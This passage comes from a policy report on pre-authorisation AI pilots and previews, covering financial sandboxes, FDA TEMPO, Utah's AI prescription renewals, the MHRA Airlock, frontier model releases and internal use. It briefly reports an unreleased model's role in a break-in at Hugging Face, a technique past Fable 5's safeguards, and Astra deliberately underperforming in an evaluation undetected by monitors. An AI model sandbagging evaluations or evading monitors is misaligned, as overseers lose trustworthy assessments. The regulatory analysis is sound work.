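Even so, some respondents doubted that a firm could learn what it needs to know from a test. They said that a model can behave very differently in practice than it did in earlier tests, and that long-term effects are hard to predict from a controlled setting. They also asked what counts as a pass, such as whether a model should predict an outcome correctly 90% or 95% of the time, and whether it should match a human or do much better. Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining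 its rapid progress?*, likewise report that firms and supervisors struggle to set thresholds for fairness. Without a threshold, it is very hard for a system to fail, and the easiest course is to leave it running.

In its proposal, the FCA gives the example of an AI model that decides who gets a loan, and suggests tracking approval rates for different groups as well as default rates in good and bad economic times. A six-month test is long enough to reveal that the model rejects too many applicants from one region, but much too short to show whether people can repay three-year loans, and it will almost never include both a boom and a recession. Historical data can fill part of the gap, as the FCA suggests, but only for the kinds of borrowers that the bank accepted in the past.

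The FCA has decided not to write special rules for AI, so an authorised bank can generally deploy an AI system without asking the FCA first, as long as it follows the existing rules. A bank that joins Live Testing gets more scrutiny than one that doesn't, so joining isn't evidence that a firm is trying to escape regulation. But a customer who hears that an AI adviser has been through the FCA's testing scheme may well wrongly assume that the FCA approved it.

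### Planned graduation and drift

A product that leaves a sandbox for the open market has graduated if somebody with the power to refuse reviewed the test and decided to let the product go further. It has drifted if the test's limits loosened or stopped mattering without such a decision, though it may end up with just as many customers.

A start-up's graduation from the 2016 sandbox is fairly easy to identify because the FCA has to grant full authorisation. If the start-up in the hypothetical debt-advice pilot had held a licence for 400 customers, it could not have reached 600,000 without the FCA changing the licence. The FCA might still have agreed to a series of small increases, each based on little evidence, but there would have been a record of each one.

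The FCA's preference for firms that will apply for authorisation within three months makes a test less likely to drift into de facto deployment, because an application forces a decision. But if a firm applies halfway through a six-month test, the FCA may have to start assessing it before the most useful results arrive. A case officer who has helped a firm towards authorisation from the first day may also find it harder to recommend a refusal. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the FCA could guard against it by having someone else take the final decision.

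Established firms can drift from testing into deployment more easily. Suppose a bank in Live Testing gives an AI adviser to 5,000 customers in April and finds no serious problems by October. The joint evaluation ends, but the bank keeps the adviser running, then offers it to 50,000 customers, and a year later to everyone. The bank's managers may have decided carefully at each step, and they remain answerable to the FCA for the results. But nobody outside the bank had to agree that six months with 5,000 customers was enough evidence to offer it to the rest.

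## How is medical AI being used on patients before authorisation?

Two American pilots let patients rely on AI systems before a regulator has approved the systems for that use. In TEMPO, a federal pilot, Medicare (the public health insurer for older Americans) pays for care that uses devices the FDA has not authorised for that purpose. In Utah, a state agreement lets a start-up's AI renew prescriptions. The UK's AI Airlock also tests medical AI, but does not use the outputs in patients' care.

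### Which devices can join TEMPO?

TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) works only alongside ACCESS, a ten-year model in which Medicare pays for managing chronic conditions. The launch date for ACCESS was 5 July 2026, according to *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists the entry conditions. A device must be finished, support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, and pose no potential for serious risk to patients. It must also aim to improve outcomes in one of four clinical areas: early risks such as high blood pressure and prediabetes; diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The manufacturer must be based in the US, which makes it easier for the FDA to inspect its records.

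The FDA has a lot of freedom in applying these conditions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the agency has not defined a practical threshold for serious risk or specified how much evidence a device needs before it joins the pilot.

The FDA exercises enforcement discretion for companies in the pilot, which means the rules remain in force but the agency does not intend to enforce some of them. These can include the rules on authorisation before sale, studies of investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. The arrangement applies only to care that ACCESS is expected to cover. A company that sells the same device for the same purpose to a clinic outside ACCESS still needs authorisation.

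The best justification for TEMPO is what the FDA can learn from ordinary use. Unlike expanded access, TEMPO can't rely on the argument that patients cannot wait, because most people with high blood pressure or depression can already get an approved treatment.

### The first four products

The FDA announced the first participant on 22 July 2026, in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). By late August it had chosen four, according to MedTech Dive. The agency expects to take up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area, or up to roughly 40 in total.

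| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI guidance and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps doctors and specialist nurses adjust blood pressure drugs for adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, which a clinician oversees |
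| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Aims to reduce anxiety and depression through a phone app, alongside therapy or medication |

(Limbic is based in London, so it presumably joined through an American company.)

The FDA states that it has not yet evaluated how effective these devices are for the uses in the pilot. To admit a device, it looks for adequate safety and a "reasonable expectation" of benefit. With HypertensionOS, the risk is low only if the supervising clinician properly checks the software's suggestions, because too high a dose of a blood pressure drug can make an older person faint and fall.

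Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI, for which the FDA has no formal guidance, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. On 18 August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency was admitting generative AI products to the pilot while still asking the public what evidence to require. That is defensible if the pilot helps to set the standard, but until there is one, the company that makes an AI therapist proposes the product's performance goals.

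### What the companies owe, and what happens if they never get authorisation

Companies in TEMPO must collect real-world data on their devices and share it with the FDA. The agency asks candidates for a plan for doing this, performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. It also asks them to propose regular reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress against their timelines.

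The FDA "expects" each company to eventually use these data to apply for marketing authorisation, and plans to discuss a timeline with each one. But its published rules set no common deadline and specify no consequence for a company that never applies.

It is fairly clear in law that enforcement discretion lasts only while the company is in the pilot, and that without it the device needs authorisation. The FDA could therefore remove a company from the pilot if it kept putting off its application, but doing so would take away a service that patients were using and that clinics relied on to earn their payments.

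### Why payment for outcomes makes the line hard to draw

ACCESS makes recurring payments to digital health companies and rewards them for patients' results instead of the number of services they deliver. A clinic using HypertensionOS has to measure its patients' blood pressure to treat them, to get paid and to supply data for the pilot. The same reading serves all three purposes, so an observer could not tell whether the clinic was running a test or providing ordinary care.

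The payments also give companies a reason to stay in the pilot. Companies have often struggled to get insurers to pay for digital products of this kind, even after FDA authorisation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025). An unauthorised product in TEMPO can therefore receive payments that many authorised products did not. The usual ban on profiting from an investigational device may not remove this incentive, because it is one of the rules that the FDA can leave unenforced. Companies still have good reason to seek authorisation, since they cannot sell the device for the same use outside ACCESS without it, but they have less reason to do so quickly.

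Medicare rewards companies whose patients improve, but that improvement isn't proof that the software works, because patients can improve for other reasons. Suppose a clinic enrols 1,000 people whose blood pressure was high at a check-up. Some of them had an unusually high reading that day and will have a lower one next time, whatever the clinic does. The average will fall, and the clinic may earn its payment, even if the software did nothing.

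Medicare could do better with data it already plans to publish. McDermott Will & Schulte report that the agency running Medicare will release results for ACCESS organisations, adjusted for how ill their patients are. Organisations that don't use a TEMPO device could serve as a comparison group for those that do, though only a rough one, because better-run clinics might adopt new software sooner.

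The number of patients could also grow without any new decision by the FDA, which has capped the number of manufacturers but not the number of patients who use their devices. A company with 200,000 patients would take up one place, the same as a company with 200. In September 2026 Medicare's managers extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). TEMPO would not automatically cover these conditions, because the FDA lists the ones it accepts. But if more clinics join ACCESS for conditions already on that list, more patients can receive unauthorised devices.

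### How Utah reduces physicians' review

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive some state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 the office announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up, on renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

Doctronic's AI can renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The agreement lists 192 medications, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests, and the AI must pass a case to a physician if the patient reports worrying symptoms or the AI detects a possible drug interaction.

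A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe in that class by itself, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The AI sends approved prescriptions straight to the patient's pharmacy, and the patient pays $4.

A batch of 250 is large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in one renewal in 100, the batch would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 22%. Combining results across several drug classes would help find errors that affect all of them, but not an error specific to one. At the later stage, with the same one-in-1,000 rate, a 10% sample would include about one of the ten serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

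Dinsmore writes that the number of renewals determines when a drug class moves to the next stage. A count alone would be a poor trigger, because Doctronic can reach 250 renewals no matter how often physicians overrule the AI. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may modify or cancel the programme if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States. It would be safer if a named official had to approve each move, based on a published limit on how often physicians disagree with the AI.

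Some of the benchmarks would not help much with that decision. JD Supra reports that Doctronic must record the results of physicians' reviews, patients' satisfaction and the time each renewal takes. The physicians' reviews are useful, but patients may be satisfied with a quick renewal even when they should have stopped taking the drug.

Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Choosing a treatment is a different task from deciding whether to continue one, so this figure can't replace results from Utah. As of April, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although an outside security test had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. Physicians were still approving every renewal then, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the AI is safe by itself.

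As of early December 2026, the state is not known to have published results or moved any drug class beyond full review. The agreement expires around early January 2027 unless the state renews it.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board objected that the state had signed the agreement without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep renewing their drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years".

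The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused the next day. It called the agreement a "controlled test" and noted that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Officials also said they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and consult practising clinicians on health care agreements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

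The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend the first stage. It is much less convincing for the next stage, when most renewals will go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them first. Consulting individual clinicians also does not resolve the complaint about the board, whose job includes protecting patients from unsafe practice.

The board's medical objection could apply even to the first stage. If the reviewing physician sees only the information that the AI collected, the physician and the AI may both miss that the patient needs a different drug. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's existing health record. It weighed the benefits of having the record against the information that prescribers routinely have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair, because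 a busy doctor who renews a prescription between appointments may not look at the whole record either.

Supporters argue that delay is dangerous too. In an example Medical Economics quoted, a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out three weeks before the next free appointment may miss doses, which makes a stroke more likely. To weigh this against the board's warning, the state would need to know how many of the pilot's patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs, and how many would have seen a doctor who changed the treatment. The first stage doesn't provide that information, because it compares the AI's decisions with a physician's but has no group of similar patients renewing their drugs in the usual way.

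### What the AI Airlock found about controlled testing

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, launched the AI Airlock in 2024. The scheme "is not a route to market", according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). Companies take part to investigate regulatory problems and must still meet the ordinary requirements before selling their products.

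The MHRA also uses "real-world testing" in an unusually narrow sense. In the Airlock, it means running a product in its intended setting on past or synthetic data, without using the results in clinical decisions.

The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock sandbox ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Three went through virtual and real-world tests, and the other four took part only in expert workshops. The agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing does not reproduce real-world performance well enough.

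The clearest evidence comes from TORTUS, an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its developer tested two safety mechanisms. The first removed invented content and worked in both virtual and real-world tests. The second protected the tool against users who tried to manipulate it. It greatly reduced content outside the tool's intended purpose in virtual tests, but had no significant effect in real-world conditions because real users rarely tried to manipulate the tool.

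The MHRA found signs of content outside the tool's purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active safeguards, and in 20% with them. The filter for invented content presumably accounted for most of the improvement, since the protection against manipulation had made no significant difference. A tool that should only record a consultation might, for example, add a diagnosis that the doctor never made. This is scope creep that nobody decided on, and limiting the number of patients would not prevent it.

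Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue images, had a sensitivity of about 91%, meaning it found that share of cancers. The figure varied noticeably from week to week, which its developer attributed to changes in the patient population. A single test on a fixed set of images would not have shown this variation.

Experts at the workshops warned, from judgement rather than measurement, that clinicians may also check a tool less carefully once it has been right for months. This matters for both American pilots because each relies on clinicians to catch mistakes. In Utah, for example, a physician who has approved 240 renewals in a row may not read the next ten very closely.

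These findings are the best argument for testing medical AI in real care, but they only partly support it. The Airlock found the problem with TORTUS without letting the tool affect patients' treatment, so developers could learn a lot by first running a system silently alongside normal care. Silent running cannot show whether doctors come to rely on the tool too much or whether patients end up healthier, because nobody acts on its output. Those questions justify using the tool on patients, and any such test should be designed to answer them.

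### The three schemes compared

| Sign | TEMPO | Utah and Doctronic | AI Airlock, Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 40 manufacturers at most; no published cap on patients | Full review for 250 renewals per drug class, then wider use | Seven products, with no patient's care affected |
| Duration and renewals | Timelines agreed with each company; ACCESS lasts ten years | 12 months | About five months of testing |
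| Who may join | ACCESS patients with listed conditions | Patients on stable treatment for chronic conditions | Companies that the MHRA selects |
| Whether users pay | Medicare pays for the care | $4 per renewal | No patients to charge |
| Use or learning | Both | Both | Learning |
| Comparison group | Not required | A physician's decision on the same renewal, at first | Varied; TORTUS ran with and without safeguards |
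| Whether outputs can be undone | Depends on the device and the clinician | Easily in the first stage, less so later | No output reaches a patient's care |
| Whether the answer can be "no" | In law yes, but no stated penalty for never applying | Yes, the state can cancel | Yes, since authorisation is a separate process |

Of the three, TEMPO is the closest to ordinary supply. It can still fairly be called a pilot because it has only four known participants and a few months of use. That would change if a company had tens of thousands of patients in the paying programme in 2028 and still hadn't applied for authorisation.

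Utah's first stage is a reasonable test of whether the AI makes the same decisions as a physician. Its second stage looks more like a working prescription service with quality checks. The Airlock is clearly a test, but it can't show whether a product improves anyone's health.

### Learner plates for medical AI

The UK may soon move closer to the American approach. On 10 September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended authorising new AI models in stages, which it compared to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would treat or help to treat patients under close supervision and tight limits, and would have to show that it is safe and performs well before getting fuller authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

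This staged approach has an advantage over TEMPO, because the regulator would authorise the first stage itself and would have to make another decision before wider use. But a model could stay at the first stage for years, just as a learner driver can keep renewing a provisional licence without passing the test. The MHRA would need to decide how long a model can stay at that stage, and what happens to the patients it is used on if it fails.

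The government has yet to publish its response. The MHRA launched the Airlock's third phase on 6 October, and this phase will focus on monitoring devices for as long as they are in use, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, has welcomed the commission's report and asked for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA (2026)).

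## How do general-purpose models reach the public before they are fully evaluated?

The maker of an AI system that only renews prescriptions knows roughly what to test. A general-purpose model can repair a payroll system, summarise a lease or advise a teenager, and no set of tests covers everything people will ask of it, so its evaluation never really ends. But a developer can complete its own planned safety tests and publish an account of the results before people start relying on the model. Developers have used public previews, trials under code names and restricted releases to chosen organisations to give people access before taking those steps. They also use unreleased models inside their own companies, where outsiders see the least.

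### From "research preview" to "experimental"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. More than a million people signed up within five days. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after launch. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023 and still labeled the free version a "research preview" that May.

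OpenAI learned from all this use, but no research question determined how many people could join or when the preview would stop. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes ChatGPT's launch as that of "a public product". By early 2023 the preview was a de facto deployment. No regulator had to approve ChatGPT, so the preview label did not help OpenAI avoid any rule. The label served mostly to warn users that the answers might be wrong.

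Google's case is more awkward because by 2025 the large developers had made public promises about safety testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, with the label "experimental". Within a week anyone with a free Gemini account could use it, and on 4 April Google began charging developers for a version labelled "preview", though it had not yet published a model card. Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

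Google published a short model card on 16 April, two months before the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments that AI developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

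The parliamentarians complained mainly about publication and Google's reply was mainly about testing, so both could be right. If Google tested the model well, users were probably no worse off without the model card. But nobody outside Google could check the testing, and Google had tied publication to a date that it alone would choose. A company with worse results could use the same label to delay reporting them for much longer.

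### Models without a name

On comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, users put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In spring 2024, models with "gpt2-chatbot" in their names appeared on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI later confirmed that one of them was a version of GPT-4o, which it launched that May.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models, listed a free model called Quasar Alpha in early April 2025 without saying who had made it. A second, Optimus Alpha, followed within days. Both were early versions of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released on 14 April. Even at release, OpenAI published no separate safety report, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

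A comparison site is much closer to a test than a marketplace is. Users see answers from two models side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and most people ask a few questions and leave. On a marketplace, a developer can connect the anonymous model to an app and serve customers with it the same day. However, votes on a comparison site measure which answer people like, and a person may well prefer a confident wrong answer about a drug dose.

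Patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they know who is running the trial, and someone has a record of what each patient received. If a small firm's app had given harmful advice through Quasar Alpha, the firm would have had no safety document to consult and no named developer to contact, only the marketplace. Anonymous model trials are usually short, which limits the damage. Their anonymity is still hard to defend outside comparison sites, where it at least keeps developers' names from influencing votes.

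### Claude Mythos Preview and its widening circle

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went instead to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all for defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the "research preview". After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed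 to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also published a long safety document, its *System Card* (2026), on the day of the announcement.

The phrase "research preview" covered a website open to the whole world in 2022 and access for about 50 vetted organisations in 2026, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how a company has limited a release.

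Access widened over the next six months. Anthropic described two of the main steps in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | The same, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
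| June | The general public | Fable 5, the next model with high-risk work blocked |
| June | A small number of trusted partners | Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant blocks lifted |
| 21 August | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | Scans of their own code by Mythos 5, but no direct access to it |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks |

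This release is far more careful than ChatGPT's. Anthropic vetted the users, restricted the uses and announced each step. It had also said from the start that the project would grow, so the growth did not break a promised limit. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

However, Glasswing was meant for use from the first day. Like the FDA's expanded access, it gave an unreleased product to people who urgently needed it, and what Anthropic learned was largely a by-product. Neither the April nor the June announcement specifies a result that would have stopped the programme from growing beyond 50 organisations. Anthropic consulted the US government but did not need any outside body's approval to choose who got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported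 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A bank that got the model in April could fix its software months before a rival that didn't.

OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. It released the model broadly on 3 September 2026, but planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to OpenAI's testers first and to other defenders later.

### Use inside the developer's own company

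While a few dozen customers had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and other work it could do by itself. In August 2026 the company disclosed another model, known only as Model 2, that appeared stronger than Mythos 5. Staff were using it heavily too, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates in its normal research.

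Some internal use is surely research, but writing code that the company then relies on is ordinary use, which can continue indefinitely. Internal use can also affect people outside the company who have never heard of the model.

Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, since deactivated, played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later.

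The break-in changed when OpenAI requires safety work. OpenAI's severe-risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, had required safety evaluations before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally carries growing risks, and said the framework would evolve to cover training too. It had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It now required monitoring of all that training, and of all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

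That same month, OpenAI found it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the time Astra came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed an alignment evaluation that could block a model before internal use.

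The most important change in any of these policies is requiring a check before staff can use a model. Google's 2025 practice tied its safety document to general availability, and OpenAI's framework tied evaluation to deployment. A check before staff use leaves much less room to argue about what counts as a release. But it is still the company's own check, and the company can change the policy.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* shows what a legal version might look like. The scheme borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A company must get permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for a safe release, and the company designs an experiment for each one. The regulator then checks the results, repeats some of the experiments itself, and issues a "model deployment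 card" that states where and how the company may use the model. Any deployment the card does not allow is illegal, including use by the company's own engineers.

*Certified Safe* grades four enforcement problems by how much more work they need. It rates secret training "shallow" because a very large training run requires a great deal of money and one of a small number of data centres. Only unsanctioned deployment gets the worst grade, "deep". A company could copy a model after a fully supervised training run and give the copy to its engineers, or it could certify one model and supply another. The proposal relies mainly on employees to report covert internal use, so it recommends legal protection for whistleblowers.

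In November 2026, internal use became a subject of argument within Anthropic and OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want them to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

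Anthropic is right about that. Keeping a model internal protects the public from outsiders misusing it, which matters a great deal if the model can break into computers. It does not protect against a model that misbehaves by itself, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. It would also remove the public release that now prompts companies to publish safety documents, while letting them keep most of the model's benefit. For example, an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

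Some of the people Mills interviewed would keep the model internal but sell its work through products for businesses and scientists, so the model could serve thousands of customers without being formally released.

### Does real use find what laboratories miss?

Developers defend gradual release by arguing that real use reveals faults that no laboratory finds. They are right that small tests usually miss rare faults, but real use also exposes people to them. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, it will do so ten times, on average, in ten million conversations. The argument therefore holds only if the company notices the first case and acts on it.

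Learning from early use also requires a gradual release. In 2019 OpenAI released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that this was useful because others could easily reproduce the work, but thought it might set a precedent. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT in this way. The service reached 100 million people in two months, which left no early stage to learn from.

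Glasswing supports the developers' case better. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and organisations clearly could not check and repair them as fast as the model found them. No laboratory test of the model would have shown that. But it showed more about the world's software and the people who maintain it than about faults in Mythos Preview. Anthropic's plan for its safeguards was the better example of learning in stages, because it planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model, where a failure would do less harm.

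Fable 5 also gives the argument some support. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Within days of the launch, the US government believed it knew of a way past them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Yet Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats the safeguards broadly. If testing before release can't remove every weakness, someone has to keep looking afterwards. Anthropic was doing so, and had started keeping customers' data for 30 days for that purpose, but the model was already available to hundreds of millions of people.

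Developers can also test models in simulations based on real tasks, instead of relying on artificial exams or real use. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Such simulations don't show how people adapt to a model over months, but they expose nobody to harm.

One kind of use also does not reveal the risks of another. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes proposals that would make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for internal research. He doubts they would help, because public chats may not reveal what a model does with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. He finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to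 build its successor, though he asks who would set the criteria.

These cases justify releasing a model to a small, monitored group and widening access if the results are good, but not releasing it to everyone on the first day and describing that as research.

### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs and ask whether AI meets them. The regulator must be able to say what the product is, verify that the tests took place, and stop people from supplying the product without permission. They find that AI falls short on all three, but they stress that the conditions may change. The FDA's powers took most of a century to develop.

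A drug stays the same, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But a developer or its customer can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further on a small set of examples or by giving it new tools. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. A regulator would probably have to treat them as two products, since the safeguards are the reason Anthropic considered one of them fit for the public.

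Frequent updates make it harder to evaluate a model fully. If a model changes every week and a full evaluation takes four weeks, the results always describe a version that users no longer have. *Certified Safe* would have a company notify the regulator before it trains a released model further to fix a safety problem. The regulator would then rerun a sample of the tests while people kept using the model. That works for two or three updates a year. With weekly updates, the retesting would never stop, and the regulator would need a way to tell small changes from large ones without testing them all.

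Under Anthropic's October 2026 access scheme, the company approves customers rather than their access to each model. Every tier includes its most capable models and "new models moving forward", which is convenient for a security team that needs current tools. The medical equivalent would be admitting a patient to a trial of one drug and then giving them every new drug the company invented.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that many outsiders see a drug trial, since hospitals run it, ethics boards review it and the FDA knows about it before it starts. But a developer can test an AI model entirely on its own computers. The US government employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Anthropic has, however, begun giving researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'.

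Seeing the tests may not be enough, either. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have decades of data on it, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do wrong. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle. The companies also struggle to evaluate their own models. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors detecting it.

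Enforcement is the one area where AI sometimes looks easier to regulate than medicine. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the poisonous sulfanilamide mixture, bottle by bottle. Anthropic received the US government's export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

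The recall was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Once people have downloaded or stolen a model, they can easily copy it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, where it poses little danger. But anyone who steals a model that failed its evaluation can still run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and not just before release.

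A model can spread through other products that use it, without anyone copying it. On 21 August 2026, Anthropic switched the scans in Claude Security, which it still labelled a public beta, to Mythos 5. It is also working with other security companies to run the model inside their tools. A hospital that buys one of these tools may never learn which model scans its code.

Anthropic's reason for this design is sound. A customer who can receive only a suggested repair can't ask the model to write an attack, so the product may be safer than the model inside it. But the companies that build these products choose their own safeguards and often know too little about the model to test it properly. A regulator would need to examine both the model and the product. If it then refused to approve the model, it would also have to consider every hospital and power company whose defences depended on the model,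 including those that had never knowingly joined a test.

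## Who consents to a test, and who is affected without being asked?

A hospital whose security software switches to a new AI model has not agreed to help test that model, and neither have its patients. Tests of unapproved products usually depend on participants' consent. Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, and is free to refuse or to withdraw later.

### What participants agree to

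| Scheme | What the person agrees to | Ethics review | How the person can leave | Who bears the cost of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | Informed consent under FDA rules | Yes, though one board member can approve a single patient | At any time | Ordinary law applies, and the form cannot waive a negligence claim |
| Federal right to try | Written informed consent, with no list of contents | None | No specific rule | Mostly the patient |
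| Montana's scheme | Informed consent and a signed patient agreement | A review board checks the consent procedure | The agreement must state the criteria for discharge | The agreement must print the state's immunity rules |
| FCA sandbox | Disclosure that suits the product | None | Depends on the product | The firm, sometimes with a guaranteed refund |
| AI Act, Article 61 | Dated and documented consent | Only where other laws require it | At any time, without detriment | The company, under ordinary law |
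| AI Act, some police tests | Nothing | Only where other laws require it | No practical way | The test must not affect the person negatively |
| TEMPO | "Enhanced consent", possibly a ticked box | The FDA may choose not to require it | From day 90 | Ordinary law applies |
| AI previews | Terms of service | None | By no longer using the product | Often the user, as far as consumer law allows |

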